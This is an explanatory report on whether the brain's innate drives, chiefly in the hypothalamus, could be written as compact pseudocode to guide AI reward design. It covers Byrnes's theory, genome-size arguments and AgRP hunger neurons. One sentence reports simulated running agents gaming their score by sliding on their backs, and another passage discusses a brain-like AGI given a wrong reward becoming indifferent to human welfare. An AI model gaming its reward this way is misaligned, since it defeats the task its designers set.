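# Can the brain's innate motivational circuits be described compactly enough to guide AI design?

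## The brain's built-in drives and what a compact description would be

Innate motivational circuits are groups of neurons that make an animal want some things and avoid others without prior learning. They make a dehydrated animal look for water, a mother mouse gather her pups, and a newborn baby spit out something bitter. In mammals, most of them are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make up less than a tenth of the human brain. A few AI researchers think that a description of what these circuits do, if it were short enough to read and program, might help engineers choose the goals of an artificial agent. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, thinks a few thousand lines of pseudocode would be enough for the hypothalamus. Others think the circuits are too intricate, too variable or too dependent on accidents of evolution to be summarized this way.

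### Where the circuits lie and how they signal

The hypothalamus sits at the base of the brain, just above the pituitary gland. It fills about 0.3% of the brain's volume in humans and 2% in rodents, according to *Construction of complex memories via parallel distributed cortical-subcortical iterative integration*. It uses the brainstem to raise or lower heart rate and blood pressure, and the pituitary to control hormones that act all over the body. It also helps regulate temperature and sleep, and it increases or decreases hunger, thirst and sexual desire, according to the 2026 review *Behavioral change*. The brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing, swallowing and vomiting, and contains simple detectors for sights, sounds and tastes. It also has neurons that supply much of the brain with dopamine, a chemical signal with a large role in learning.

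Much of this work serves homeostasis, the process of keeping a bodily quantity such as temperature or blood salt within a workable range. Physiologists often describe a homeostatic system as pushing the quantity toward a target value, called the set point. Some corrections happen inside the body, as when a cold person shivers and gets goosebumps. Others need behaviour, so the cold person is also motivated to put on a coat. Some innate drives, such as aggression and parental care, do not hold any obvious bodily quantity steady.

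When other cells excite a neuron enough, it sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre. At the fibre's end, the pulse releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap, the synapse, and excites or inhibits the next cell for a few thousandths of a second. Many neurons in the hypothalamus also release neuropeptides, short proteins that can drift well beyond the synapse and act for minutes or longer. For example, neurons in the lateral hypothalamus respond to hormones that carry information about nutrition, such as insulin and leptin. They release the neuropeptide orexin, which affects dopamine elsewhere and so changes how rewarding food is, according to *The influence of the subcortex and brain stem on overeating*. Neuropeptides can make a short description easier to write, because a slow signal that reaches many cells at once can sometimes be treated as a single variable, such as "short of food".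 They also make it harder, because a diagram of the connections between neurons would omit that signal.

### What a reward function is

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. DeepMind's program AlphaZero played chess against itself and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The only other information it had about chess was the rules. It started from random play, overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, and, once fully trained, lost none of a hundred games against it. Stockfish, by contrast, evaluated positions using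 a long list of features that people had written and tuned, including the worth of each piece, the shape of the pawns, the safety of the king, and a bonus for holding both bishops.

During training, AlphaZero predicts how each game will end. Training reduces a loss that includes the squared error (*z* − *v*)², where *v* is the prediction and *z* is the actual result. Some dopamine neurons respond much like an error of this kind, firing more when things turn out better than the animal expected. This is a main reason to think that brains do something like reinforcement learning.

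In his Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone points out that a reward for survival or reproduction alone would arrive too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and company. So if brains have a reward function, it is likely to look more like Stockfish's list than AlphaZero's three numbers.

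### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out producing signals that are useless to the animal and becomes useful only by learning. This learning subsystem consists of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. From birth, it follows rules set by the genome and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Byrnes does not consider the cortex a blank slate, because in his view the genome supplies its learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning speed, much as an engineer does for a neural network whose connection strengths start at random.

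On this view, differences in reward signals explain why animals with similar learning machinery behave so differently. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) gives a simplified example in which the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

Much of the same essay's case rests on an argument about eyesight. Mice run without training from a dark shape growing larger overhead, which is often a diving bird. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, evolution could not have tied this response to a neuron there, because the neuron that comes to represent growing dark shapes will differ from mouse to mouse, and some mice may have none. The detector must therefore be in tissue whose layout the genome fixes in advance, and mammals have a second visual system like this in the brainstem, the superior colliculus. The argument also creates a problem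 for Byrnes, because people have strong feelings about learned ideas such as debt or popularity, which no genome could have labelled. His answer is part of his account of human social instincts.

As evidence, Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. He also argues that a genome of less than one gigabyte could hardly specify the connections of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells one by one. But he says most of his confidence comes from how many facts about the brain he has explained while assuming the hypothesis. That support is weaker than it sounds, because he both picks the facts and judges the explanations.

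Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems resembles an older theory with a bad reputation. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul MacLean described a "triune brain" in which evolution had stacked an emotional brain on a reptilian one and a thinking brain on top of both. He likened the layers to "three interconnected biological computers", a phrase that *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes in rejecting the model. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, report that neurobiologists long ago gave up the idea of newer structures piled on older ones, although psychology textbooks still teach it. Byrnes agrees with them and acknowledges the resemblance, but he sorts brain parts by whether they learn, not by their age. Both of his subsystems existed in simpler form in the earliest vertebrates half a billion years ago, and both have grown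 since. MacLean also grouped the hypothalamus with the amygdala and hippocampus, while Byrnes puts it in a different subsystem from them. The case against the triune brain is mostly about evolutionary order, so it neither refutes nor supports Byrnes's division.

### Business logic

Software engineers use the term "business logic" for code that states particular real-world requirements one after another. Byrnes's illustration is a tax program that attaches a certain form if the company is in California or Texas. He thinks the genome must contain the biological equivalent, and his own examples run from getting goosebumps in the cold to a bundle of responses to undernourishment: feel hungry, find food more rewarding, slow growth and fertility, feel less pain. An invented version of that last rule might read:

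```
if energy_store < low_mark:
    hunger = strong
    reward_for_eating = reward_for_eating * 3
    pain_signal = pain_signal * 0.5
```

The numbers are arbitrary. The third line changes what the animal will learn to do, because it alters the reward function, while the fourth changes what the animal tolerates right now. Nobody could derive either line from a theory of learning. We can see in hindsight why a starving animal should ignore a sore paw, but we have to study a given species to find out whether it has such a rule and how strong the rule is.

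Physics is compact because a few equations cover endless cases. Business logic is a collection of unrelated rules, so its description needs a separate entry for each one. The hypothalamus could have a compact description without any deep principle behind it, as long as the list has a manageable number of entries and each entry is short.

### What neuroscientists dispute

Byrnes expects disagreement from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whose tradition holds that the cortex has innate modules for particular tasks, and from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whom he places close to that tradition. He also criticises two 2019 papers, one by Anthony Zador and one by Blake Richards and colleagues, for discussing learning and innateness in the brain as a whole without addressing whether the cortex and brainstem differ. Marblestone, though an ally,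 calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

A reader who replied under Byrnes's essay gave a concrete example of the objection about the cortex. When experimenters keep an animal's eyelids shut from the start, neurons in its visual cortex still respond best to edges at particular angles, and the inputs from the two eyes are already sorted, which looks like preset content. Byrnes allows that learning may begin before birth, and that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may serve as practice data before the eyes open. He may be right, but if early spontaneous activity counts as training, order in an unused cortex is no longer evidence against learning from scratch, and only experiments that remove or scramble the activity can test the hypothesis. The reader also asked when a growing brain counts as "initialised", and thought the choice a matter of taste. Byrnes instead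 proposed asking whether code that does what the cortex does, for the same reasons, would look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The two largely agreed on that version of the question.

The amygdala is harder to fit into Byrnes's account, because he assigns both it and the nucleus accumbens to the learning subsystem, yet innate reactions to smell depend on amygdala circuits. A baby mouse, for example, runs from the smell of a fox even if it has never met one. In *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour*, Root, Denny and colleagues (2014) found that innate attraction and aversion to odours both need a stereotyped circuit from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that, in mice, neurons toward the front of the cortical amygdala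 project mainly to another part of the amygdala and those toward the back mainly to the nucleus accumbens, with separate pathways for attraction and aversion.

Byrnes saw the problem early, writing in *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* that his picture requires smells to reach the hypothalamus or brainstem by a route that avoids the amygdala and the cortex. He has since pointed to an obscure pathway that may do so. Such a route alone would not explain Root and colleagues' finding that the amygdala circuit is necessary, but it could train the amygdala early in life. *Acquisition of innate odor preference depends on spontaneous and experiential activities* (2021) keeps that possibility open, because it found that even a preference biologists call innate can depend on what happens during a critical period. Byrnes also says he would not be surprised by minor exceptions to his scheme.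 If this is one, some innate rules sit outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a description of those two regions would miss them.

Critics have also questioned the other half of the division, the idea that the steering subsystem mostly does not learn. In *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2021) gave one class of inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus of rats a light-sensitive protein, so that green light through an optical fibre silenced them. They then silenced the neurons during a sound that preceded a mild electric shock to the feet. Inexperienced rats learned to fear the sound just as well with the neurons silent. But in rats that had earlier learned to associate a cue with sugar pellets, silencing the neurons slowed fear learning, and the deficit remained in a later test without silencing. A further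 experiment compared rats that had experienced a light followed by food with rats that had gone through the same routine without the food, and only the rats with the food experience needed the neurons to learn the fear normally. The groups were small, with four to seven animals each, but both experiments showed that earlier reward learning changed whether the neurons were needed.

Sharpe (2023) concludes that the lateral hypothalamus arbitrates learning, pushing behaviour toward or away from important events and opposing learning about neutral ones. The review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* also describes a role for the region in learning which cues predict food.

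Byrnes accepts that the hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience, but thinks they do so through a few special-purpose variables. For example, the superior colliculus keeps its map of sights aligned with its map of sounds, and corrects the alignment if an animal wears prism glasses. He guesses that this might take as few as eight adjustable numbers. Sharpe's rats could fit this account if experience of food cues turns on something like a switch. But they could instead have stored particular associations in the hypothalamus itself, in which case a written list of rules would leave out part of what drives the animal. Silencing neurons can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows that the neurons are needed for learning at a given moment, not where the memory is stored.

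### Three levels of description

People disagree about how long the description would be partly because they are describing different things. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. AlphaZero shows how much these can differ, and the invented hunger rule can be divided the same way.

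| Level | AlphaZero at chess | "If energy is low, tolerate more pain" |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The move with the best expected result | A balance between the risk of injury and the risk of starving |
| By what procedure | A search through possible games, guided by a network that learns from self-play | A multiplier that shrinks the pain signal as stored energy falls |
| In what material | Thousands of specialised chips | Particular neurons, peptides, receptors and connections |

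AlphaZero's goal fits on one line, and its procedure, including the training formula, takes a few pages. A full description of the trained program would also include every connection strength in the network, and a description of the hardware would be even longer. Descriptions of the hunger rule also grow as they add detail, from one sentence to four lines of code to a research literature.

Short descriptions also predict less. An opponent who knows that "AlphaZero plays to win" can expect to lose but cannot predict the next move. A drug developer cannot use "hungry animals accept more pain" to predict what happens after blocking a certain receptor. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. The developer needs details of the tissue, while someone designing an artificial agent can often work from a description of the procedure, which is the level of Byrnes's business logic. For the same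 reason, the thousands of cell types in maps of the mouse brain do not translate directly into lines of code, though they may still be evidence about how many lines there are.

Even at one level of description, length depends on what the reader already knows. In an animal, the single variable `energy_store` in the invented rule would have to summarise several hormones, nerve signals from the gut and recent meals. A description that only names the variable leaves that summary unexplained.

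### Existence, discovery and use

Whether a short description exists depends partly on what counts as one. In this report, a compact description must be short enough for people to write, read and program, and it must predict the behaviour of interest. The genome is a description of a sort, since it fits in under a gigabyte and, given a womb and an environment, builds the whole animal. It doesn't meet this standard because it specifies how to grow tissue, and nobody can predict behaviour by reading it.

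A compact description of a circuit may exist even if researchers fail to find it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can calculate this length for every object. Researchers could therefore spend decades collecting exceptions to their proposed rules without showing that the circuit is complicated. In practice, they have to guess a rule, silence or excite some neurons, and see whether the animal does what the rule predicts.

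Neither answer settles whether the description would help anyone design an AI. AlphaZero has no drives copied from animals. Marblestone grants that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes expects a different kind of system, brain-like AGI, which would learn and choose goals roughly as brains do. In his 2026 update to the series, he argues that such a system would have a slot in its source code for a reward function, that its builders could put anything there, and that the wrong choice would produce an agent indifferent to human welfare. A designer worried about that would have little use for the rules about goosebumps or salt, and would mainly need the ones behind compassion and friendship. A complete account of the rest of the hypothalamus could still leave those out.

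## The estimate that the hypothalamus fits in a few thousand lines

In a 2022 review of *The Heart of the Brain*, a book about the hypothalamus by the Edinburgh physiologist Gareth Leng, Byrnes guessed that "reasonably-comprehensive pseudocode" for the human hypothalamus would run to "maybe a few thousand lines". He added, "Certainly not millions." He described the first figure as a low-confidence feeling but did not hedge the upper limit, which is roughly a thousand times larger. The evidence for the two claims also differs.

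Byrnes gave two reasons for this estimate. First, the genome has only 25,000 genes with which to build the entire brain and body. Second, he had reviewed what biologists know about AgRP neurons, a group of cells that drives eating, and found that their inputs and outputs looked like sensible rules for a hungry animal. He said his list of those rules was incomplete and that the hypothalamus has many dozens of such groups, perhaps hundreds.

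A total of 3,000 lines would allow 30 lines per group if there are 100 groups, or ten if there are 300, including the code that connects each group to the others. The estimate therefore depends on AgRP neurons being fairly typical, and they may not be. Researchers have studied them unusually closely because of obesity, and their purpose is easy to guess, which makes it easy to write rules for them.

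On the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, Marblestone similarly suggested that evolution built a lot of complexity into the brain's loss functions, the scores that a learning algorithm tries to reduce. Different brain areas would have different loss functions, which would switch on at different stages of development. He called this "a lot of Python code, basically", but gave no figure for its length.

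### Leng on what an explanation takes

In *Book review*, the physiologist Dervla O'Malley reports that Leng compares the hypothalamus to Europe, with many small, noisy nations, each containing several clans that communicate in different chemical languages. The clans are groups of neurons that share a characteristic set of active genes, and they use different combinations of more than a hundred known neuropeptides. When Byrnes tried to learn the hypothalamus with flashcards, he found that its visible anatomy helped little. The suprachiasmatic nucleus had a single memorable job, setting the daily rhythm, but the arcuate nucleus contained at least a dozen clans with unrelated jobs.

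Some of Leng's views suggest that a short description of the hypothalamus is possible. He thinks that hypothalamic behaviours depend less on the map of connections than on where the peptide receptors are, so a description might leave out most of the map. He also warns against looking for a purpose in every molecule, because "not everything produced by a cell necessarily matters". Many cells make traces of a peptide that probably do nothing, and a description could leave these out too.

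Researchers still have to find out which things those are. Leng argues in the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford that one population of cells can regulate several functions at once, and that understanding this requires knowing how different parts of the same neuron control their secretions independently. Physiologists needed decades to work out how oxytocin neurons produce a single reflex, the release of milk. Byrnes concluded from the book that a full explanation, from proteins up to behaviour, is very hard but possible where enough people spend years on it. He thinks it is much easier to learn roughly what a group of neurons does and why that is useful to the animal, and his few thousand lines would record only this kind of knowledge.

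### How much of the genome could describe one small region

DNA uses four bases, so each base carries at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, which gives a maximum of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how much brains differ between people, compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

The number of genes is a less useful limit than the genome's size in bytes. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, somewhat fewer than Byrnes's 25,000, but the correction hardly matters. Cells switch genes on in combinations, so one gene can take part in many rules, and many of the switches lie in DNA outside the genes, which a count in bytes includes and a count of genes leaves out.

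At 25 bytes a line, 775 megabytes would hold 31 million lines, so that figure alone does not rule out millions of lines. A tighter limit has to leave out DNA that does nothing and DNA that builds the rest of the body. The futurist Ray Kurzweil attempted this in 2010. He put the genome at 800 million bytes, compressed it to 50 million by removing redundancy, assigned half of that to the brain, and converted those 25 million bytes into a million lines of code.

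Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is too low for the lossless compression he described, which must allow the original sequence to be recovered exactly. The best lossless programs still need about 1.6 bits per base for human DNA, or about 620 megabytes in all. The genome's many repeated stretches are hard to compress because mutations have made the copies differ. His figure, of which he assigned half to the brain as a round number, makes more sense as a guess about how much of the genome matters. Roughly a tenth of human DNA shows signs that natural selection has preserved it, and a tenth of the uncompressed genome's 775 megabytes is 78 megabytes, fairly close to his 50 million bytes.

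If we accept his 25 million bytes for the sake of argument, the limit for the hypothalamus depends on its share of them:

| Share of the brain's genetic information | Bytes | Lines at 25 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, its share of brain volume | 75,000 | 3,000 |
| 3% | 750,000 | 30,000 |
| 30% | 7,500,000 | 300,000 |

The top row matches Byrnes's estimate, but it is the hardest to defend, especially for Byrnes. In his theory, the cortex and cerebellum are large because they repeat a few designs many times, while the hypothalamus is a list of separate rules. The hypothalamus should then account for a much larger share of the genome's information about the brain than of the brain's volume. The large number of cell types there also suggests this. So the genome gives some support to "certainly not millions", as long as something like Kurzweil's 25 million bytes is right, but it is not enough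 to distinguish a few thousand lines from a few hundred thousand.

These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be much lower. DNA has to specify how to make a neuron's membrane, pumps and channels, none of which would appear in pseudocode about hunger. A large genome also doesn't imply complicated drives. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, but nobody thinks it has far more instincts.

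### Kurzweil against Myers

A press report brought Kurzweil's calculation to the public and added that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, attacked the premise that the brain's design is in the genome, writing, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." For Myers, the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings, and the same stretch of DNA has different effects depending on which cell it is in and that cell's history.

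One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. He said Kurzweil would reduce its sequence of 184 amino acids to about 12 bytes of code. That figure is unfair, because the plain sequence takes 138 bytes (three bases per amino acid, at two bits per base) and Kurzweil had not claimed that every gene could be compressed as much as the genome overall. But Myers's argument doesn't depend on the figure. RHEB helps control how cells grow by acting on other proteins. Biologists discovered this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the rest, and they could not have learned it from the sequence, whatever its length.

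Kurzweil replied that Myers had misunderstood what the calculation was for. He said he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and that he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. The calculation was one of several arguments against the idea that a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He also pointed to repetition in the brain, saying that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a commentary written that week, noted that both men now agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining the brain. They still disagreed about whether the size of the genome limits the brain's complexity.

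In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers argued that the size of the genome doesn't limit how much information the brain contains, because the genome starts a process and later events add information to it. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that little information is needed to create operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word. He accepted that the cortex is repetitive, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the genome does not specify the differences.

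Information theory can settle part of this. Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Then, apart from small corrections,

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(cell machinery and physics) + K(experience and chance)

Kurzweil counted only the first term on the right. Myers was correct that the other terms exist, and the last one is enormous for an adult's memories. His software comparison fits those memories well because they come from outside, as Microsoft Word does.

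It fits innate drives less well. If all healthy mice share a drive despite different experiences and different accidents of development, those experiences and accidents can't specify it. The specification must come from the genome, the machinery that reads it, and features of the world that every mouse meets, such as gravity. The machinery contributes a great deal, including the chemistry by which proteins fold, but it also builds other organs, such as the liver, and closely related species share nearly all of it. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes two species of deer mice that dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Their young dig like their biological parents even when the other species raises them. The mice must inherit the difference between the two burrowing programs, and the natural place to look for it is the difference between their genomes, which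 is much smaller than either genome.

For innate drives, then, Kurzweil had the stronger argument about length, once the machinery is included, but Myers had the stronger argument about understanding. Myers described the genome as "molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic", which resembles Byrnes's business logic, but the conditions Myers meant concern which proteins are present in a cell. The DNA contains no rule like "If hungry, tolerate more pain"; that rule emerges only after development has built an animal that can be hungry.

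### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, uses the same arithmetic to ask instead how a small genome can produce a working brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand synapses each. Naming the target of one synapse takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list of the 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador concludes that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small. Dividing by the genome's 6.2 billion bits gives a factor of about 600,000, slightly less than six orders of magnitude. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse and still finds a shortfall of more than ten thousandfold.

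Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". The tiny worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem. It has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection needs about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold around 200 million. The genome could in principle specify the worm's wiring connection by connection. A mammal's genome has to supply rules that generate the wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" or "connect to cells that carry this surface marker".

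The bottleneck applies to the hypothalamus too, even though it is small. Byrnes found an estimate that a rhesus monkey's hypothalamus has 6 million neurons. At a thousand synapses each, a list of their connections would take about 17 gigabytes, or 22 times the size of the whole genome. A map of connections between regions is much smaller. In 2019, Larry Swanson and colleagues divided the hypothalamus into 130 regions, counting both sides of the brain, and found evidence for 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections between them. Recording whether each possible connection exists takes about two kilobytes.

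This gives a better argument for short descriptions than any gene count. Evolution could not have set each connection in a monkey's hypothalamus individually, so the monkey's innate drives have to work without exact wiring. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. If two people have the same drives despite different wiring, a description of those drives can omit the differences in wiring. But the genome could still contain a great many separate rules about cell types, which the bottleneck limits much less tightly.

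Zador argues that the genome "doesn't encode representations or behaviors directly", only wiring rules and patterns of connection, which is awkward for Byrnes. If Zador is right, pseudocode for the hypothalamus would be a human-written summary of what the finished circuit does, not a translation of anything in the DNA.

### Networks grown from small genomes

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a small genome can specify a network that works from birth (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used two artificial neural networks. The larger one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the smaller one acts as the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular markers of real neurons. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength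 of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the large network.

They trained the two in alternation. First the large network practised its task briefly. Then the small network learned to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as well as it could, and its imperfect copy became the large network's next starting point. For digits they repeated this 500 times. In effect, they were looking for a genome *G* that makes

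*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*)

as small as possible, where *E*₀ is the error of the newly built network before any practice of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and *γ* sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and minimised the error.

| Task | Compression | Performance before any practice |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct; ordinary training reaches 98% |
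| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct; ordinary training reaches 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score |

Random guessing would score 10% on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the digit network's generated connections, its initial score fell to chance, so the score depended on how the connections were arranged, not just on their typical strengths.

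In HalfCheetah, networks trained in the ordinary way often found odd ways to score, such as sliding along on the animal's back, while those built from a small genome ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks also adapted faster than direct copies of ordinary trained ones. But compression did not always help with new tasks. A genome trained on digits made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower. One trained on photographs helped with house numbers, and the benefit came from the early layers, which handle simple visual features. Copying only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

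These experiments show that a small set of wiring rules can produce a skill that works immediately, but they are much weaker evidence about how real genomes do it. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that letting the trained connections rewrite the genome in each generation is biologically unrealistic, since animals do not pass on what they learn this way. Their best ratio, about 3,500, is also well short of the factor of 600,000 that a human brain would need, although they argue that the required genome grows only slowly as networks get larger. Their decoder also leaves out the chance involved in real development, but *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the genome gives probabilities for connection strengths instead of fixed values.

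In the most recent experiment, described in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a network from copies of one module. One of its tasks was to read a stream of ones and zeros and report whether the last *n* digits add up to an odd or an even number, for every *n* up to a limit. Each time the network mastered a length, the researchers added a module and raised the limit. Earlier work had shown that the links between modules could not simply be copied along with the modules, so the researchers used a small network to generate them.

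With 80 neurons per module and a limit of 40 digits, there are about 240,000 of these links. Training them directly means adjusting each one, and the number grows with every added module. The size of the generating network stayed nearly constant as the tasks got harder. The links it generated also resembled each other from module to module, unlike directly trained links, and in networks with small modules they withstood random damage better. The result supports Kurzweil's point that repeated structure takes little information to specify. Repetition shortens the description most for the cortex and cerebellum, and least for a region like the hypothalamus, whose parts have different jobs.

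### Short specifications without short explanations

The small genome that scored 94% on digits consists of 1,973 numbers, which fit on a few pages. Anyone can program and run it. As a compact description, it is short and predictive, but it isn't readable, because a person reading the numbers would not learn how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

DNA may have the same problem. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose that the genome resembles a generative model, an AI system that learns a compressed code for something like pictures of faces and can expand the code into new faces. In their account, evolution sets the model's weights, and development expands the code into an organism. They argue that this explains why most traits depend on many genes. If they are right, there may be no stretch of DNA that corresponds to one of Byrnes's lines, even where the behaviour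 follows a simple rule.

*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) also argues that organisms inherit the mechanisms that generate a network rather than the network itself, and that noise during development produces variation nobody could predict from the genome alone. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) is more hopeful. It takes the genome's limited capacity as the main evidence that brain wiring follows a simpler set of rules, and looks for a low-dimensional representation of the wiring in a mouse's visual cortex. The capacity argument implies that a shorter code exists, but a person may not be able to interpret the code's dimensions.

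Rule 110, a mathematical system, shows that a short description can produce behaviour that is hard to predict. Each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible cases, so a single byte specifies the whole rule. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general shortcut can predict what every starting row will eventually do. In the hard cases, one has to run the rule.

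A drive can also take much less code to describe than DNA to build. Evolution needed a great deal of DNA to make neurons that release milk in pulses, but "when the pups suckle, release milk" is one line. A drive may be easier to summarise than the tissue that produces it because natural selection acts on what the drive achieves, even if the mechanism is messy. Whether that holds for most of the hypothalamus depends on its circuits and can't be determined from the size of the genome. The estimate of a few thousand lines therefore rests on Byrnes's other reason, which is that he looked closely at one group of neurons and could work out the rules.

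## Hunger neurons in the hypothalamus

AgRP neurons are a small population of cells in the arcuate nucleus, near the base of the hypothalamus. Activating them makes a fully fed mouse eat voraciously, while silencing or destroying them makes a mouse stop eating, and it may starve. Byrnes's estimate of a few thousand lines rests largely on these cells. Experiments since 2015 have contradicted part of the standard account of how AgRP neurons work, so these neurons are also an example of what happens to a short description when new evidence arrives.

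### A first program

AgRP neurons respond to hormones, nutrients in the gut, and the sight, smell or taste of food. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* (2020) notes that these inputs act at very different speeds.

| Input | Effect on AgRP neurons | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Ghrelin, a hormone mainly from the stomach | Excites | Seconds to minutes after an injection |
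| Leptin, a hormone from body fat | Inhibits | Long term |
| Peptide YY, cholecystokinin and amylin, hormones that rise after eating | Inhibit | Minutes |
| Calories in the gut | Inhibit | Minutes, during and after a meal |
| Sight and smell of food | Inhibit | Seconds |
| Taste of food | Inhibits | While the animal eats |

The last row looks odd because a good taste usually encourages eating. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* explains that different brain systems use taste for opposite purposes at the same time.

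On the output side, active AgRP neurons make a mouse look for food, work for it and eat it. They also raise its tolerance of pain and reduce the energy its body spends, including on heat. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation of AgRP neural activity* (2023) describes the effect on energy spending. A first program might use only the hormones:

```
hunger = baseline
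hunger = hunger + a * ghrelin
hunger = hunger - b * leptin
hunger = hunger - c * peptide_YY
hunger = max(0, hunger)
if hunger > threshold:
    if food_in_reach: eat()
    else: look_for_food()
reward_for_eating = reward_for_eating * (1 + d * hunger)
pain_signal       = pain_signal * (1 - e * hunger)
heat_production   = heat_production * (1 - f * hunger)
```

The letters stand for numbers that someone would have to measure. The program is close to what most physiologists believed before 2015, which was that AgRP neurons monitored the blood, became more active as the body ran short of energy, and kept the animal eating until its hormones recovered. It correctly predicts that a fasted mouse eats more than a fed one, that ghrelin makes a fed mouse eat, and that a hungry mouse will press a lever for food.

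### The neurons quieten before the first bite

Nobody had yet recorded these neurons in a mouse that was free to eat. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they fire, and recorded the glow through an optical fibre in the brain. This method produces a single signal for the whole population, so it can miss a minority of cells that behave differently. An injection of ghrelin raised the signal by 71% within five minutes, as the program would predict. The researchers then gave the mice a pellet of chow, expecting the signal to fall gradually as the mice ate.

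In mice that had fasted overnight, the neurons' activity fell almost at once by 37%, with a time constant of 20 seconds (the time taken for about 63% of the drop). Video showed that 96% of the drop had happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper about the size of a pellet had little effect.

The program needs more than an extra input. If we only added a line that subtracts from `hunger` whenever food is in view, the simulated mouse would search for food, find it, and lose interest, whereas a real mouse would eat it.

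Chen and colleagues suggested that AgRP neurons anticipate the effect of a meal, and several of their results support this. Chow had no clear effect on the neurons in well-fed mice, but peanut butter reduced their signal by 24% in fed mice and 54% in fasted ones. Peanut butter in a container that the mice could not open also reduced the signal, but by less. When the mice could only smell it, the signal fell by 12% and recovered within eight minutes. When the researchers took chow away after two minutes, the neurons became active again, but the recovery had a time constant of 258 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the drop.

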